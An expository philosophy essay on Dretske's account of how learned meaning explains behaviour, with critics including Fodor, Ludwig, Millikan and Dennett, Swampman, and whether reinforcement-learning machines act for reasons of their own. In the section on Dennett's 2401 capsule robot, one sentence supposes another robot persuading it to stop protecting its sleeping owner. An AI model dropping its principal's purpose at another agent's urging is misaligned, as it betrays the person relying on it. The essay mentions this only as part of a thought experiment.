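In *Explaining Behavior*, Dretske looks to the past for the role that meaning plays in explaining behaviour. He first defines behaviour, and Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, illustrate his view with a rat. If an experimenter lifts the rat's paw, the paw moves but the rat has not done anything. When the rat presses a lever, the movement has a cause inside the rat. Dretske calls this inner state C and the movement M, and he identifies behaviour with the process of C causing M, not with M alone.

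A process can have both a triggering cause and a structuring cause. Suppose a friend's garage door opens on a warm afternoon because the warmth bent a metal strip in a thermostat, closing a circuit that started the motor. The warmth is the triggering cause. Perhaps your friend connected the thermostat to the door to let the dog out in hot weather. Whatever led him to wire it that way is the structuring cause, which explains why warmth opens the door rather than having some other effect. Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, draws the same distinction with a computer, where moving the mouse is the triggering cause of the cursor's movement and the hardware and programming are its structuring causes.

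Dretske applies this to people. When a queen enters a room, her entrance causes a duke to believe that she has entered, and this belief makes him stand up. Her entrance is the trigger. A physiologist could trace every step from the duke's eyes to his knees without explaining why this belief makes him stand rather than do something else. Dretske claims that when we ask for someone's reasons, we are always asking for a structuring cause.

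The fact that the thermostat's strip indicates temperature helps explain the wiring, because the installer chose the strip for that reason. But this explanation relies on the installer's thoughts, so Dretske's recipe excludes it. He needs a process that connects C to M because of what C indicates, without anyone having to think about it.

Dretske finds an answer in learning. Before training, some state of a rat's brain already indicates that a light is on, but it doesn't make the rat press a lever. Eventually the rat presses the lever by accident while the light is on, and gets food. It gets nothing for pressing in the dark. Gradually the state that indicates the light comes to cause pressing. If the food had depended on a bell, a different state would have come to cause it. So the fact that the state indicates the light helps to explain why it now causes the rat to press the lever.

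According to Dretske, this is also how C acquires the function of indicating the light. C now represents that the light is on, and it can do so falsely, for example if a reflection sets it off. He regards such a state as a simple belief, borrowing Frank Ramsey's idea that a belief is a map "by means of which we steer". The rat learns only because it tends to form links between inner states and movements that bring it food, and Dretske identifies this tendency with a basic desire for food.

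### A toy learner

A made-up learner shows how the explanation works. It has one inner state, C, and one movement, pressing a lever. A number w measures how strongly C tends to cause pressing. At first w is 0, and the learner presses only now and then by accident. Each time it presses while C is on, w changes by

0.2 × (reward − w).

Suppose C indicates that food is available, so every such press brings food, which counts as a reward of 1. The first press raises w from 0 to 0.2. The second raises it by 0.2 × 0.8, to 0.36. After n rewards, w is 1 − 0.8ⁿ.

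| Rewards so far | Strength of the link, w |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.89 |

A second learner has the same parts and the same rule, but is in a place where C doesn't indicate food. A press while C is on is equally likely to bring food or a mild shock, which counts as a reward of −1. The link in any one such learner drifts up and down, but the average over many of them stays at 0. What C indicates in each place explains why C usually gains control of the lever in the first learner and usually doesn't in the second, although the rule includes nothing about what C indicates.

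The second learner has a 1 in 16 chance of getting food after all of its first four presses. If it does, its link will stand at 0.59, the same as the first learner's after four presses. The two are then internally identical, and both may press when C comes on. On Dretske's theory, only the first has a state that represents food, because C gained its influence there by indicating food, whereas in the second it did so by luck.

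Real nervous systems seem to contain links of roughly this kind. Lockery and Stich describe experiments on the sea slug *Aplysia*, which pulls in its gill when something touches its siphon, a fleshy spout. Each sensory neuron in this reflex responds to touch on its own part of the siphon. Experimenters shocked the animal's tail whenever one of these neurons was active. Afterwards that neuron produced a stronger gill response, but another neuron, whose activity they had not paired with shocks, did not. Later work traced the difference to the junctions between the sensory neurons and the motor neurons that move the gill.

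The slug gets the shock whatever it does, while the rat gets food only if it presses the lever. Lockery and Stich argue that this difference doesn't matter here, since in both cases the state that gains control is the one that indicates the relevant stimulus. It also doesn't matter that learning in the slug strengthens an existing connection rather than building a new one. These experiments support Dretske's account of how a state gains control of a movement, but they can't show that a slug has beliefs.

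### Which of the things it indicates does a state represent?

In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor objected to the special place that Dretske's earlier theory gave to the learning period. He argued that nothing marks the moment when a child stops learning what a bird is and starts merely using what she has learned. Without such a moment, we can't say which of her responses fix the content of her concept and which are mistakes. Fodor also argued that a distant aeroplane would have set off the same internal structure if someone had shown her one during the lessons. The structure was therefore already responding to anything that was either a bird or an aeroplane that looked like one, so she makes no mistake when she later calls an aeroplane a bird. Dretske could not solve this by saying that her teacher meant to teach her about birds, because his theory would then depend on the teacher's thoughts.

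Dretske has a better answer in his 1988 theory. He no longer needs learning to end at a definite point, only an explanation of how C came to control M. Aeroplanes that the child never saw played no part in her being praised, so they are not part of that explanation. But her actual history may still fit several candidates for what C means.

Lockery and Stich show this with butterflies. Monarch butterflies store a foul-tasting substance from the milkweed they eat. Viceroys look like monarchs but taste fine. A bird has eaten several nasty monarchs, one harmless monarch, and a viceroy or two, and now avoids anything that looks like them. Lockery and Stich treat indication as a strong correlation, so they say that the bird's inner state indicates nasty monarchs, monarchs in general, and the wider class of monarchs and viceroys. This leaves open which of these the state represents.

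On Dretske's rule, the bird's internal state represents whichever of its triggers explains why the state came to cause avoidance. The bird learned only from nasty monarchs, so the state represents nasty monarchs. But if an experimenter feeds a rat after only some of the presses it makes while a light is on, the same rule implies that the rat's state represents only the flashes that were followed by food, although the rat has surely learned about the light in general. If a state instead represented whatever sets it off, the bird would also be right about viceroys, which look like monarchs, and could never be wrong about anything.

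Dretske's high standard for indication makes that second result hard to avoid. If viceroys are common enough to count as a real possibility, the state makes it certain only that a butterfly of a certain appearance is present, not that it is a monarch. His test with rust and air doesn't help either, because it works only when the child can tell water from rust, and the bird can't tell a viceroy from a monarch.

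Human beliefs are much more precise. Oedipus believed that Jocasta would be a good wife for him, but not that his mother would be. A man may believe that the stone in his wife's ring is a diamond even if he could not tell a diamond from glass. Lockery and Stich conclude that Dretske's account is useful for explaining animal behaviour but does not explain beliefs like these. Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, a thesis on Fodor and Dretske, likewise argues that Dretske's functions do not explain how the mind's intentionality arises from natural relations.

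According to Lockery and Stich, Dretske thought human beliefs differed from a rat's mainly in belonging to a much richer network. That may help with the diamond, because the man also believes that diamonds are hard and expensive, and that a jeweller could check. The bird has no comparable way to find out that viceroys are different. But Dretske would then need to explain how a network of crude contents produces precise ones, and his account of rewards doesn't explain that.

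### Does the meaning arrive too late?

Even if we could settle what C represents, it is doubtful that this could explain why C causes M. Kim, Lynne Rudder Baker and Dennett each raised a version of this doubt around 1991, when the collection *Dretske and His Critics* appeared. Baker thought the explanation was circular, because C's meaning is supposed to explain why C causes M, but C has no meaning until it causes M. Dennett thought that nothing in the brain could respond to meaning directly, so at best, learning or evolution can build mechanisms whose physical workings correlate with meaning.

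Ludwig sets out the difficulty most clearly. On Dretske's theory, "C represents F" means roughly that C came to cause some movement because C indicated F. So if we say that C causes the movement because it represents F, we are saying that C causes the movement because C causes the movement because it indicated F. That makes no more sense than saying that a bridge fell because it fell because of a flood. The flood explains the fall, and the fact that it does so is not a second cause. Ludwig concludes that C causes the movement because it indicated F in the past, not because it represents F.

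Ludwig points out that almost everything would represent something if Dretske dropped the troublesome part of his account and said that a state represents whatever it indicated in the past. This is because almost everything that lasts for any time has indicated something.

In a 1991 reply to an earlier version of Ludwig's paper, Dretske argued that content explains behaviour by pointing to what really caused it. Similarly, calling skin sunburnt explains the damage by saying that the sun caused it, although being sunburnt did not cause the damage. Ludwig finds this implausible and asks why we wouldn't simply mention the past indication. One answer is that we rarely know the details, just as we can recognise sunburn without knowing which afternoon caused it.

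Giving this reply means conceding that representing F is not itself a cause of the behaviour. Whether this defeats Dretske's account depends on what he meant by "meaning". He regarded indication as natural meaning, the sense in which smoke means fire. Natural meaning helps to explain why C causes M, but beliefs have the kind of meaning that can be false, which does not help to explain this.

Another objection is that neuroscience can explain how C came to cause M as well as what sets it off. A neuroscientist could describe the changes at each junction between the slug's neurons without mentioning what any neuron indicates. The toy learner's rule uses only w and the reward, so w would still have reached 0.89 if someone had delivered ten rewards in a place where C indicated nothing. Kim (1991), in *Dretske on how reasons explain behavior*, treats Dretske's question as part of the general problem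 of how anything mental can cause anything physical, and Ludwig credits Kim with the general form of this objection.

According to Ludwig, Dretske acknowledged in 1991 that he had not clearly separated two problems. The first is whether reasons can still explain anything once neuroscience has given a complete account. The second is how a fact that lies partly outside the brain, such as what a state indicates, could affect behaviour. Dretske agreed that his theory mainly addressed the second.

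It addresses the second problem quite well. Changing what C indicates in the toy learner's surroundings usually changes the rewards, and therefore the link. The vending machine is similar. A coin's value makes no difference when someone drops it into the slot, but that value explains why manufacturers build machines that respond to discs of that size and weight. The soprano case is different, since no one makes glasses that break at high notes because of what singers' words mean.

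### Reasons for new actions

Some critics deny that reasons have to be causes. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* gives the example of a man who is leaving to visit a friend when his wife asks him to post a letter. If a judge later asked why he had posted it, he might begin by saying that he was on his way to his friend. The paper argues that this helps explain what he did, although his wife's request, not the visit, caused him to post the letter. It adds that Dutch has separate words for the cause of an event ("oorzaak") and a person's reason ("reden"), and that the English "because" hides the difference.

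The example is weaker than it looks. The paper says that his wife would not have asked him if he had not been going out, so his visit did play a causal part. Also, one word may name a kind and another a narrower kind within it, as "animal" and "dog" do, so Dutch vocabulary can't show that a reason is never a cause. The paper is right that we sometimes give reasons to justify what we did, but people can also justify an action by a reason that had nothing to do with why they did it. We need a way to tell such reasons from the ones people acted on, and causation is the obvious candidate.

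Another complaint, according to Figdor (2003) in *Can mental representations be triggering causes?*, is that Dretske explained only why one type of state causes one type of movement, when many critics wanted to know how content makes a difference on each particular occasion. Dretske can reply that a structuring cause is relevant on every occasion, because the trigger would not have had its effect without it. If someone wired your garage door to a thermostat last year, the wiring still helps explain why the door opened today.

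This answer works only if the state keeps producing the kind of movement it came to control during learning. But a belief's effects depend on the believer's other states, as functionalists pointed out against behaviourists. In Ludwig's example, the belief that someone has insulted you may lead you to do nothing, to shout, or to spend a month planning revenge. If C gained its content by coming to cause one kind of movement, that history can't explain why it later causes a different kind.

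Dretske could say that learning gives C a more flexible role, in which its effects depend on the other states present. Ludwig doubts that simple rewards could establish such a role. A reward strengthens whatever links between states were active just before it, regardless of what the states are about. In the flexible role, however, each state's effects have to fit its own content and the contents of all the others. Most of what people do for reasons requires states with this role. For example, someone who learns that her train is cancelled may hire a bicycle for the first time, although no past reward has linked that belief to hiring one.

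## Must a machine have learned in order to have reasons of its own?

On Dretske's theory, a machine has reasons of its own only if, through its own learning, its internal states came to control its behaviour because of what they indicate. Dretske developed this historical requirement over about fifteen years, beginning with *Machines and the mental* (1985). There he agreed with Searle that a computer's symbols can mean something to its users without meaning anything to the computer.

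Dretske (1993), in *Can intelligence be artificial?*, applied the requirement to intelligence. *Intelligence as a measure of information conversation ratio*, a reader's notes on that paper, reports that he distinguished two uses of the word. One treats intelligence like wealth, which only people with more money than average have, and the other treats it like money, which everyone has to some degree. On the second use, which the notes attribute to philosophers, a brilliant chess program might have no intelligence and a rat might have a little. In *Machines, Plants and Animals* (1999), Dretske added that being an agent takes more than having thoughts and doing things, because "the thinking must explain the doing."

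### A thermostat, a flower and a bird

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out Dretske's theory as three conditions on a piece of behaviour:

1. The system has a type of internal state that correlates with some feature of its surroundings.
2. The system learns to behave in this way when it is in that state.
3. It learns to do so partly because the state correlates with that feature.

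"Correlates" is looser than Dretske's standard for indicating, but the difference doesn't matter for the three systems below because they all meet the first condition.

| | Thermostat | Scarlet gilia | Bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the inner state indicates | The room is cold | It is the height of summer | There is a red pellet in view |
| What the state causes | The heating comes on | The flowers change colour | The bird pecks |
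| Why it has that effect | An engineer connected it that way | The plant inherited genes that build the connection | Pecking at red pellets has brought this bird good food |

This thermostat, like the one on the garage door, has its effect because of what the engineer who connected it believed, so the reasons for the arrangement are hers. If she had wrongly thought that its metal strip responded to damp, she would have connected it to a dehumidifier, and it would have stayed connected however badly it worked.

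The scarlet gilia is a wild plant whose flowers turn from red to white during the summer. Red flowers attract hummingbirds, and once the hummingbirds have left, white ones attract hawkmoths. Nobody designed the inner state that triggers this change. It is now common because plants in which it triggered the change at the right time left more offspring. But what the state has indicated during an individual plant's life has made no difference to what the state does in that plant. If someone grew the plant in a greenhouse without moths, its flowers would still turn white.

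The bird learns much as Dretske's rat did. Its visual state indicates red pellets from the start, but begins to control its pecking only after the bird has tried a few and liked them. If red pellets had tasted foul, the same state would have come to make the bird turn away, without anyone having to understand what the state indicated. Dretske concludes that the bird pecks because it thinks there is a red pellet in front of it, and that this is the bird's own reason.

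In 1991 Dennett asked why learning should give a system reasons of its own if evolution and design don't. One reply is that if learning weren't required, we would have to count thermostats and flowers as agents. Butlin finds this reply unsatisfying, and it does assume that thermostats and flowers aren't agents, which Dennett could question. Dretske has a better answer for the thermostat, because his recipe for thought can't include an engineer's thoughts. That doesn't exclude the flower, which had no engineer. Butlin suggests that an agent may also need some independence from the information that shaped its initial form. The bird has this independence, unlike the flower, but we still need an explanation of why reasons require it.

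Dretske's requirement doesn't restrict what a system is made of. According to Butlin, Dretske wrote in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, because being artificial is incompatible with being a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since *Explaining Behavior* mentions artificial networks that learn. The two are consistent if "artificial" describes how a system came to control its behaviour, not what it is made of. A silicon bird that learned to peck at red pellets would meet all three conditions, but a real bird would not if a surgeon had connected the relevant neurons the night before.

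In an essay quoted in *Robot Intentionality III*, Dretske points out that nobody can make a genuine $100 bill in a basement. The result may pass as genuine, but only the right authority can issue real money. Similarly, under the historical requirement, an action can perfectly imitate one done for the agent's own reasons and still not be done for such reasons, because of where it came from.

### Loading a machine in advance

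Paul McNamara (1993) replied to Dretske's 1993 paper in the same issue of *Philosophical Studies*. His *Comments on "Can Intelligence Be Artificial?"* distinguishes a system's acquiring a representational state from a state's becoming representational. A man can become a landlord by buying a house that already has tenants, or by renting out the house he has always lived in. In the second case he acquires no new house, but the status of his old one changes. McNamara suggests that engineers could similarly load a machine with states "destined" to acquire particular contents once it starts interacting with the world. The contents would be predictable and would affect what the machine does.

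The toy learner from the last section had one inner state, C, and a link of strength w between C and pressing a lever. Each press while C was on changed w by 0.2 × (reward − w). Suppose an engineer sets w to 1 at the factory instead of 0. On the first morning, the learner presses the lever whenever C comes on because the engineer set the link that way.

Where C indicates food, every press brings a reward of 1, so the link changes by 0.2 × (1 − 1) = 0. Where food and shocks are equally likely, the average reward is 0 and the link tends to fade. After ten presses its average strength is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. By then, what C indicates helps explain why the link is still strong where C indicates food and usually weak where food and shocks are equally likely. Although the engineer installed the link, the learner's own experience explains why it has lasted.

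Dretske can hardly say that experience is of the wrong sort if it keeps a connection that would otherwise have faded. In the sea slug, learning strengthened a connection that already existed, and Lockery and Stich saw no reason why it should have to build a new one. Keeping a connection seems no worse than strengthening one. McNamara describes the result as a tempered version of the classical dream in AI, which was that the right program would give a machine thoughts as soon as someone switched it on. Under Dretske's requirement, the machine also needs a period of use and a program that experience could have changed. A machine with permanently fixed settings would never qualify, however long it ran.

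A critic will point out that the machine does exactly the same things on the tenth day as on the first. Its history is different by then, and Dretske has to say that this difference is enough to turn its movements into actions.

### The man from the swamp

The best-known test of this idea is a 1987 thought experiment by the philosopher Donald Davidson about a being with no past. Davidson is standing near a dead tree in a swamp when lightning strikes. His body breaks down into its elements, and by coincidence the tree turns into an exact physical replica of him, made of different molecules. The replica, Swampman, goes to Davidson's house and seems to write articles on philosophy. Nobody can tell the difference, but Davidson thought that Swampman couldn't recognise Davidson's friends, because he had never met them, and that he didn't mean anything by the sounds he made or have any thoughts.

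Ruth Millikan had described a similar duplicate in 1984 and had also denied it any beliefs, hopes or fears. *On Swampkinds* (Millikan 1996) explains that Davidson objected that such a duplicate lacks the years in which a person learns what words and things are, while she objected mainly that it lacks an evolutionary history. Nothing in Swampman's head is there because it helped his ancestors, so nothing in it has a proper function. She remarks that if his brain makes good soup for cannibals, that is as much its function as thinking is.

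Dretske accepted the result in *Naturalizing the Mind* (1995) and extended it to experience, so his Swampman feels nothing either. To make this easier to believe, he imagined that lightning in a scrapyard produces a duplicate of his old car, a Toyota Tercel. The original's petrol gauge is broken. The matching part in the duplicate behaves the same way, but Dretske thinks it isn't broken, because nobody put it there to measure petrol and so it isn't failing to do anything.

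The car illustrates well how a function can depend on history. It is less persuasive about minds, since we have no strong feeling that the duplicate's gauge must be measuring something, but most people do feel that Swampman is thinking. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* expresses this feeling by adapting Shylock's speech from *The Merchant of Venice*, asking whether Swampman doesn't have eyes, hands and senses, and whether he doesn't laugh when tickled.

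McNamara's distinction makes the result a little less strange. Swampman is like a preloaded machine, except that nobody loaded him. When he greets Davidson's wife and she smiles back, the link between seeing her face and greeting her survives for the same kind of reason that the toy learner's link did. So even on Dretske's account, Swampman would start to have reasons of his own as his experiences began to maintain his habits.

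### Would two laboratories notice?

Many philosophers object that what a creature can do now should settle whether it has thoughts. Andrew Richmond gives this objection a new form in *What Really Lives in the Swamp?*, a paper accepted in 2025. Richmond imagines that Davidson goes to one neuroscience laboratory and Swampman to another, and that neither group of scientists knows which man it has. Both groups scan their subject's brain, test his memory and work out how he finds his way around. They explain his behaviour by attributing representations to him, and their models predict it equally well.

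Richmond concludes that the success of these explanations doesn't depend on the subject's history. If we should define representation by its role in science, as most of his opponents believe, the definition shouldn't require a history.

Millikan had already argued that Swampman is irrelevant to science. A student can learn about frogs in general by dissecting one frog, because frogs are alike for a reason. They inherited copies of the same genes and faced similar pressures. She calls a group whose members are alike for a reason a "real kind". Swampman and Davidson belong to one, since they have the same inner structure, and Davidson and you belong to another, since you are both human. The only real kinds that include both you and Swampman are very broad ones, such as physical objects. We can still infer that Swampman salivates, because humans do, so Davidson probably does, and his duplicate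 would too. The inference is sound, but in her view it depends on how philosophers described Swampman, not on any natural connection between him and us. So human psychology doesn't cover him, and he can't be a counterexample to a theory of human thought.

Richmond accepts that Swampman is no counterexample, but thinks the case can still show which parts of an explanation explain anything. Researchers found out what makes a toad snap at prey by showing it cardboard shapes. Nobody objects that cardboard isn't prey, because the researchers only want to know which features they can remove without affecting the toad's response. Imagining Davidson without his history tests our explanations of him in the same way.

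Some of his opponents reply that Swampman soon acquires a history, since he starts learning when he stands up. Richmond answers that we can examine him in the laboratory before he has learned anything.

This is a strong argument about the notion of representation that neuroscientists use, but it is weaker against Dretske's claim about reasons. Richmond explicitly sets aside how Swampman came by his abilities and considers only how his brain produces them. But Dretske thinks that when we ask for someone's reasons, we are asking for a structuring cause, which is whatever made a state have this effect and not another. If the two laboratories tried to find out why seeing Davidson's wife makes their subject smile and not frown, the true explanation would involve decades of meetings with her in Davidson's case and a lightning strike in Swampman's.

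Dretske's view still has an awkward consequence. If we explain Swampman's trip to the fridge by saying that he thinks there is beer in it, we can predict that he will open the door, look behind the milk and complain if he finds nothing. Dretske has to say that this explanation is false, even though everything we would infer from it comes true.

### What would his thoughts be about?

People who credit Swampman with thoughts have to say what fixes the content of those thoughts. The obvious suggestion is his present dispositions. He is disposed to react in a special way to one particular woman, so perhaps his "wife" thoughts are about her, whatever happened before today. Millikan argues that dispositions can't fix content.

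Suppose first that only Swampman's actual dealings with things determine what his thoughts are about. He may have a thought that seems to be about molybdenum and never come across any for the rest of his life. He may also see his wife's sister Elise in the garden one evening, take her for his wife, and never find out. His actual reactions include this mistake, so they can't by themselves determine which woman his thought was about.

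We might then add what Swampman would do in other circumstances, but we have to decide which circumstances are relevant. If his wife wore a perfect disguise, he would not recognise her. If a stranger in Australia who looks just like her moved to his town, he would greet the stranger. He would say "rabbit" to the mechanical rabbits at a theme park. If he had very poor eyesight, we would have to decide whether to imagine him with glasses and, if so, whether to allow him an electron microscope as well. Which conditions are normal depends on the kind of creature or on how someone was trained, so counting only normal conditions does not by itself settle which ones are relevant. Millikan can tell a viola from a violin at close range but not from thirty feet. She argues that only her own history makes close range the right distance for judging her concept, and Swampman has no such history.

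She admits she is shifting the burden of proof by asking her opponents for a principle and rejecting the candidates she can think of. That is fair, because they do owe us a principle. But history doesn't always settle what a state represents either. The bird that learned to avoid monarch butterflies had the right kind of past, which still left open whether its inner state represented monarchs or only nasty ones. And even if Swampman's "wife" thoughts had no definite object, he might still do sums in his head. Millikan would deny this as well, because she thinks nothing makes it correct or incorrect for Swampman to use his brain in a particular way. Her denial depends on her theory of functions, not on the difficulty about disguises.

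### Machines that learn from rewards

Some people refuse to draw any conclusion from Swampman because he is so unlikely, but machines that learn are now common. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* uses them to argue that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, a network built in 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories through supervised learning, in which a training procedure compared its label for each picture with the correct one and adjusted its connections. A pattern of activity came to cause the output "panda" because it correlated with pictures of pandas. AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions, although it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything.

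Butlin thinks that systems trained by reinforcement learning are different. Such a system tries out actions and receives a numerical reward, which may come only after several steps, and its actions affect the situation it faces next. One common method keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of how much reward will follow in the long run from taking action a in situation s. After each action, the system moves its estimate in the direction of this error:

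R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward it has just received, s′ is the new situation, a′ is the best action available there, and γ is a number that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a robot starts in a corridor, opens a door and plugs itself into a charger in the next room, which brings a reward of 1 and ends the run. All its estimates begin at 0, γ is 0.9, and the robot corrects each estimate by half the error. On the first run, the estimate for opening the door stays at 0 because opening it brings no reward and every estimate in the next room is still 0. Plugging in has an error of 1, so its estimate rises to 0.5. On the second run, opening the door still brings no reward, but it leads to a room where plugging in has an estimate of 0.5. The error is therefore 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, and the estimate for opening the door rises to 0.225. The robot is beginning to open the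 door because of what it can do afterwards.

According to Butlin, this sensitivity to what actions lead to gives a system goals and makes it an agent. AlexNet lacks it, since calling one picture a panda has no effect on which picture comes next. Dretske might answer that he had already excluded AlexNet by requiring a desire, which he found in the rat's tendency to form whatever links bring it food. But AlexNet tends to keep whatever connections reduce its errors, and Dretske would have to explain why this isn't a desire for fewer errors, which Butlin's extra condition would allow him to do.

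Butlin (2023) goes further, arguing in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that reinforcement learners meet plausible conditions for a minimal form of agency, and that those which search ahead using a model of their surroundings are capable of something we may reasonably call action for reasons. Such a system learns what each action leads to, then compares possible sequences of actions before choosing one. If the robot finds the door jammed, it can work out that another corridor leads to the same room and take that route for the first time.

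That bears on Ludwig's complaint that simple rewards can't explain new actions, such as hiring a bicycle when a train is cancelled. A robot that searches ahead can use what it has learned about the corridor to make different movements, depending on where it is and what it is trying to reach. But this improvement comes partly from departing from Dretske. The robot learns where the corridor goes by going down it, whether or not a reward follows. Unlike the rat's information about the light, this information doesn't have to gain control of one particular movement before the robot can use it.

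Dretske's requirement concerns how an internal state came to control behaviour, and it allows for basic likes and dislikes that the system did not learn. So a machine's goal can be its own even if engineers chose the reward, just as we credit a rat with reasons even though it did not choose to like food.

More recently, philosophers have discussed what this sort of agency amounts to. Some prefer to describe an artificial agent by a profile, in which it may be strongly goal-directed but have little autonomy or ability to plan. Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, treats reinforcement learning as the basis for agency in artificial systems and asks whether such an agent could be morally responsible, and so appropriately praised, blamed or punished. Having learned reasons is clearly not enough for moral responsibility. A dog that has learned where the sausages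 are steals them for reasons of its own, but few people think it deserves blame as a human thief does.

### One lesson and three robots

Animals can't copy what they have learned into another animal's brain, so Dretske could speak of a system's "own" learning without saying what makes it the system's own. The phrase becomes ambiguous with machines, because what one machine has learned can be copied into another.

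Suppose a warehouse robot has an inner state that indicates a wet floor. At first the state has no effect on the wheels. The robot skids, loses reward, and gradually learns to slow down whenever the state occurs. Its owner then copies all its settings to a second robot of the same model. A technician who has never seen those settings works out the same ones from the physics of tyres and types them into a third robot. All three robots now slow down on wet floors. Whether they do so for reasons of their own depends on how we read the requirement that a machine must have learned.

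| What the requirement demands | Robot that learned | Robot with copied settings | Robot set by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| This robot did the learning itself | Yes | No | No |
| Some robot's learning explains the settings | Yes | Yes | No |
| This robot's experience created the settings or has kept them in place | Yes | Not yet | Not yet |
| Nothing about the past | Same answer as the others | Same answer as the others | Same answer as the others |

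The first reading is closest to Dretske's words, but it leaves unclear whether the first robot would still have any reasons if its computer failed and the owner restored last night's backup onto a new one. If the learner was the old computer, the robot's reasons are gone, although it carries on as before. If the learner was whatever the backup preserves, the second robot seems to have just as good a claim to the same past.

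*Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* doesn't settle the matter. It counts a system as an agent even after engineers switch off its learning, because its outputs still result from what it learned. It also attributes agency to particular implementations, not algorithms, so the second robot is a separate case. The second robot meets the paper's formal definition, which requires an agent's outputs to result from "a process which includes learning", but fails the requirement stated elsewhere in the paper that the system itself must have undergone such a process.

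It also denies agency to a network trained by supervised learning to imitate a reinforcement learner, on the grounds that the network's own training took no account of the consequences of actions. The second robot differs from such an imitator, though one might apply the same argument to its copied file. It has the same connections that the first robot formed by skidding, whereas an imitator need only match the original's behaviour and may do so through quite different connections.

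The second reading better fits Dretske's aim of explaining why a state controls a movement without relying on anyone's thoughts about what the state indicates. The second robot has its settings because floors were wet when the first robot's state occurred. The owner chose to copy them, but she could do that without knowing what any of the numbers did. The technician's knowledge of tyres explains the third robot's settings, so that robot is in the same position as the thermostat. If she had typed the numbers at random, the robot would be like Swampman, because its settings would be due to chance.

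On the third reading, which follows McNamara's suggestion, the difference between the last two robots is temporary. Once they have driven over some wet floors with their learning switched on, their own experience will explain why their settings have lasted. If the owner switches learning off before either robot leaves the factory, neither will ever qualify as having reasons of its own. Those who think that only present organisation matters will consider these histories irrelevant. They are committed only to saying that either all three robots have reasons or none does.

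But the second reading makes it harder to exclude the flower. The scarlet gilia also has connections copied from earlier individuals, and those connections helped its ancestors because their inner states indicated midsummer. Dretske can reply that none of those ancestors learned anything. No plant's connections changed because of what its inner states indicated, and plants with worse connections left fewer seeds. The first robot's connections did change for that reason, and the owner copied the result. That is a real difference, but it is not obvious why it should decide whether a system has reasons, especially since people are born with many connections they did not acquire by learning.

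## Is human meaning any less borrowed than a machine's?

Searle and Dretske both think that people have original intentionality and that ordinary computers have only what their makers and users lend them. Dennett thinks this contrast is a mistake. In "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality" (1987) he recalls discovering how many of his colleagues accepted it. He had suggested to Fodor and others that they begin a discussion of error with a simple case, a vending machine that accepts a worthless metal disc. Dennett had assumed that Fodor agreed with him, but Fodor replied at once that the case was irrelevant because Searle was right about artefacts.

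### A coin detector in Panama

Dennett describes a coin detector in a drinks machine, which he calls a "two-bitser" after "two bits", American slang for a quarter (25 cents). The device goes into a certain physical state, Q, when someone puts in a quarter. Some discs of the right size, weight and metal also put it into Q. We call those cases mistakes because the people who made and use the device wanted it to detect quarters. Nothing inside it makes it a detector of quarters rather than of quarters and discs.

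Now suppose someone ships the device to Panama, where the quarter-balboa is legal tender. American mints struck these coins from the same stock as quarters, and Dennett learned from a coin dealer that standard vending machines can't tell quarters from quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984. The device works exactly as before, but different cases now count as mistakes.

| What puts the device into Q | In the United States | In Panama |
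|---|---|---|
| A U.S. quarter | Correct | Mistake |
| A quarter-balboa | Mistake | Correct |
| A metal disc | Mistake | Mistake |

The meaning of Q is less obvious when the device accepts its first coin in Panama. Dennett thinks, as Millikan does, that it depends on why the device is there. If the owner of the local Pepsi-Cola franchise chose the device because it can detect quarter-balboas, Q already means that a quarter-balboa is present. If the device arrived by accident, Q means nothing at first, but will mean this once people notice the device is useful and start relying on it. A counter inside the device that still showed ten years of American coins would not change what Q means.

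Searle, Fodor and Dretske can accept all this, because they regard talk about what Q means as a mere manner of speaking. They disagree with Dennett about people. Suppose someone takes Jones to a planet that has "schmorses" instead of horses, and only trained biologists with special equipment can tell the two apart. Jones sees a schmorse. Anyone who believes in original intentionality will say there is a fact about whether he mistakenly thinks he sees a horse or correctly thinks he sees a schmorse, even if nobody can discover it. Dennett thinks that Jones is just a much more sophisticated two-bitser, and that there may be no such fact.

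### Asleep until 2401

The two-bitser won't persuade anyone who thinks that people are nothing like coin detectors, so Dennett adds a more elaborate machine. Suppose you want to experience the 25th century, and the only way is to sleep in a capsule until 2401. The capsule will need power and protection for over 400 years, and you can't rely on your descendants to provide them. You could build it in a well-chosen spot, but someone might later build a motorway there. So you install it in a giant robot that can move away from danger and find new sources of energy.

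You will be asleep, so the robot has to make its own plans. Other people may have had the same idea, and your robot may have to compete or form alliances with theirs. It will need to monitor its own internal states and will probably be able to report on them. Dennett expects it to do well in a Turing test. It might start projects that take a century, and another robot might even persuade it to stop protecting you.

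If no artefact has original intentionality, the robot's plans have only the meaning they derive from your purpose in building it. But Dennett points out that the biologist Richard Dawkins described living things, including us, as survival machines for their genes. We exist because bodies like ours helped to preserve genes, although we can ignore that and choose our own goals. So if the robot's meanings are derived, ours are too, from natural selection. Dennett concludes that a memorised shopping list is no more intrinsically about groceries than a written one.

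Dennett thinks natural selection favours designs for reasons, even though it has no foresight and represents nothing. Hearts spread because they pump blood, for example, not because they beat with a pleasant rhythm. This gives him a reply to the objection that we can't have derived our purposes from natural selection because it has none. If anything has original intentionality, he says, it is natural selection.

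That is hard to accept, because the spread of hearts doesn't seem to be about anything. But Dennett's challenge to his opponents doesn't depend on this claim. The meaning of the ink on the walker's card depends on people who use English. You had to build the robot, but it then operates for centuries without anyone interpreting its states. In this respect it is more like us than like the card. His opponents therefore have to explain why being built by an engineer rules out original intentionality if being produced by natural selection doesn't.

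### The intentional stance

Dennett also has a general theory of belief that treats people and machines alike. On his view, a system has beliefs if we can reliably predict its behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it. He calls this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. For example, you could try to predict a chess computer's next move by tracing the currents in its chips or by studying its program, but it is usually much easier to suppose that it wants to win and believes its queen is in danger, and then work out what it would be sensible to do.

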